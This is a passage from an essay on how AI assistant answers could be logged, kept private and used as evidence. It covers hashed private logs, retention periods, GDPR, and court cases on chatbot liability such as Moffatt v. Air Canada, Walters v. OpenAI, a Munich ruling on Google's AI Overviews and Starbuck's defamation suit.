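The log of the clinic booking contains the user's heart condition, medicines and appointment. A record detailed enough to resolve a dispute could also embarrass or harm the user if it leaked. C2PA warns in its white paper that prompts may contain personal information, and tells software makers to obtain consent before embedding them. If the full prompt were embedded in a signed answer, everyone who received the advice about ibuprofen could learn that the user had had a heart attack.

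Splitting the record makes sense. The list of sources can accompany the answer, since it usually reveals little beyond the topic. The prompt, the fetched text and the actions can stay in a private log. The signed answer could include a hash of that log, so a court could later check that the company had produced the right log. The company should add a long random number to the log before computing the hash. Otherwise, someone could guess a short prompt, hash the guess and see whether it matched.

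Different people need different parts of the private log. The user should be able to see all of it except security details that would help an attacker. The clinic has a good reason to learn that the model supplied the word "uncoated", but not to read the rest of the conversation. An auditor who wants to know how often links support the claims they are cited for can work from a sample with names removed, although health questions can identify people even without names. A court may need the complete record of one conversation.

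Courts can order AI companies to keep records they would normally delete. In May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output because the *New York Times* and other publishers suing for copyright infringement wanted it as evidence. OpenAI, which normally removes deleted chats within 30 days, objected that the order would override its users' privacy choices. The duty to keep new data ended that September, but the court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, including those of people who had no part in the lawsuit.

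Deleting logs early protects users from this kind of disclosure but can destroy the evidence they need. In England, someone usually has three years to sue for a personal injury. If a company deleted its logs after 30 days, the aspirin user's lawyer would find nothing five months later. The six months China requires for unlabelled content would be just long enough in this case, but not for a user who took longer to connect the advice with the injury.

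Storage cost is a weak reason to delete saved sources early. Suppose an assistant gives a million answers a day and saves ten pages of text for each, at 20 kilobytes a page. That adds up to 73 terabytes a year. At about two cents per gigabyte per month, a typical price for cloud storage, keeping a full year's text would cost roughly $1,500 a month. Privacy is a much better reason. The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it, though it lets them refuse a deletion request if they need the data for a legal claim.

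One compromise is to base how long the log is kept on what the assistant did. The record of a question about a film could be deleted within days. For medical advice or a submitted form, the company could keep the sources and actions for three years, encrypted with a key that only the user holds. The user could then open the log for a lawyer, but the company couldn't read it or share its contents. The drawback is that the user would control the evidence. A clinic might need the log to defend itself, and a user who lost the key would lose the record too.

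### Who answers for the harm?

A log can show what happened, but a court still has to decide who is responsible. Courts have issued relatively few rulings on AI-written statements so far, and those rulings have depended on different questions.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong answer to a customer. After a death in his family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It answered that customers could apply for the discount after travelling, but linked to a page stating that they couldn't. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why a customer should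 have to check one part of a company's website against another. Air Canada had to pay about C$650 in damages.

Linking to the correct source didn't protect the company. That is encouraging for the aspirin user, whose provider might also argue that it linked to the warning. But Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the conversation, which most users don't do when advice seems fine, and the tribunal didn't need to know why the chatbot gave the wrong answer.

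The user's access to the source helped OpenAI win *Walters v. OpenAI* in a Georgia court in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as someone accused of embezzlement. The journalist had a copy of the complaint, had seen ChatGPT's warnings about its limits, and soon established that the accusation was false. The court found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, and that Walters hadn't shown fault or damage. The ruling would be less helpful to a provider whose user believed the answer and had no document to compare it with.

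In June 2026 a Munich court held that Google's AI Overviews are the company's own statements, which makes Google liable for false claims in them (Stanciuc, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*, 2026). The court didn't treat the summaries as protected search results (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026). Google said it would appeal. If the reasoning survives, adding links to a false summary probably won't make it someone else's statement. Stanciuc notes that the decision could then reach every AI system that answers questions.

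American law makes it harder for public figures to win defamation cases, because they must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over false accusations by its AI models, some of which, according to the lawsuit, cited sources that didn't exist. Google failed to have the case dismissed on 24 July 2026, as reported in Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). But no court has decided whether Google is liable.

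Starbuck's evidence of malice includes what the chatbot wrote about Google's motives. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) calls this theory "sensational". It is also weak, because a chatbot that can invent an accusation against Starbuck can just as easily invent a confession by Google. A model shouldn't write its own log for the same reason. Records of when Starbuck complained, who at Google read the complaints, and what the models wrote afterwards would be much better evidence of what the company knew.

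The aspirin user's claim would be for an injury caused by carelessness, so the user wouldn't have to prove malice. The user could use a log to prove what the assistant advised and whether the model had received the warning about coated tablets. The user would still need medical evidence that the ibuprofen contributed to the heart attack, and a court would have to decide how much care a provider owes to someone who asks a general assistant about medicines.
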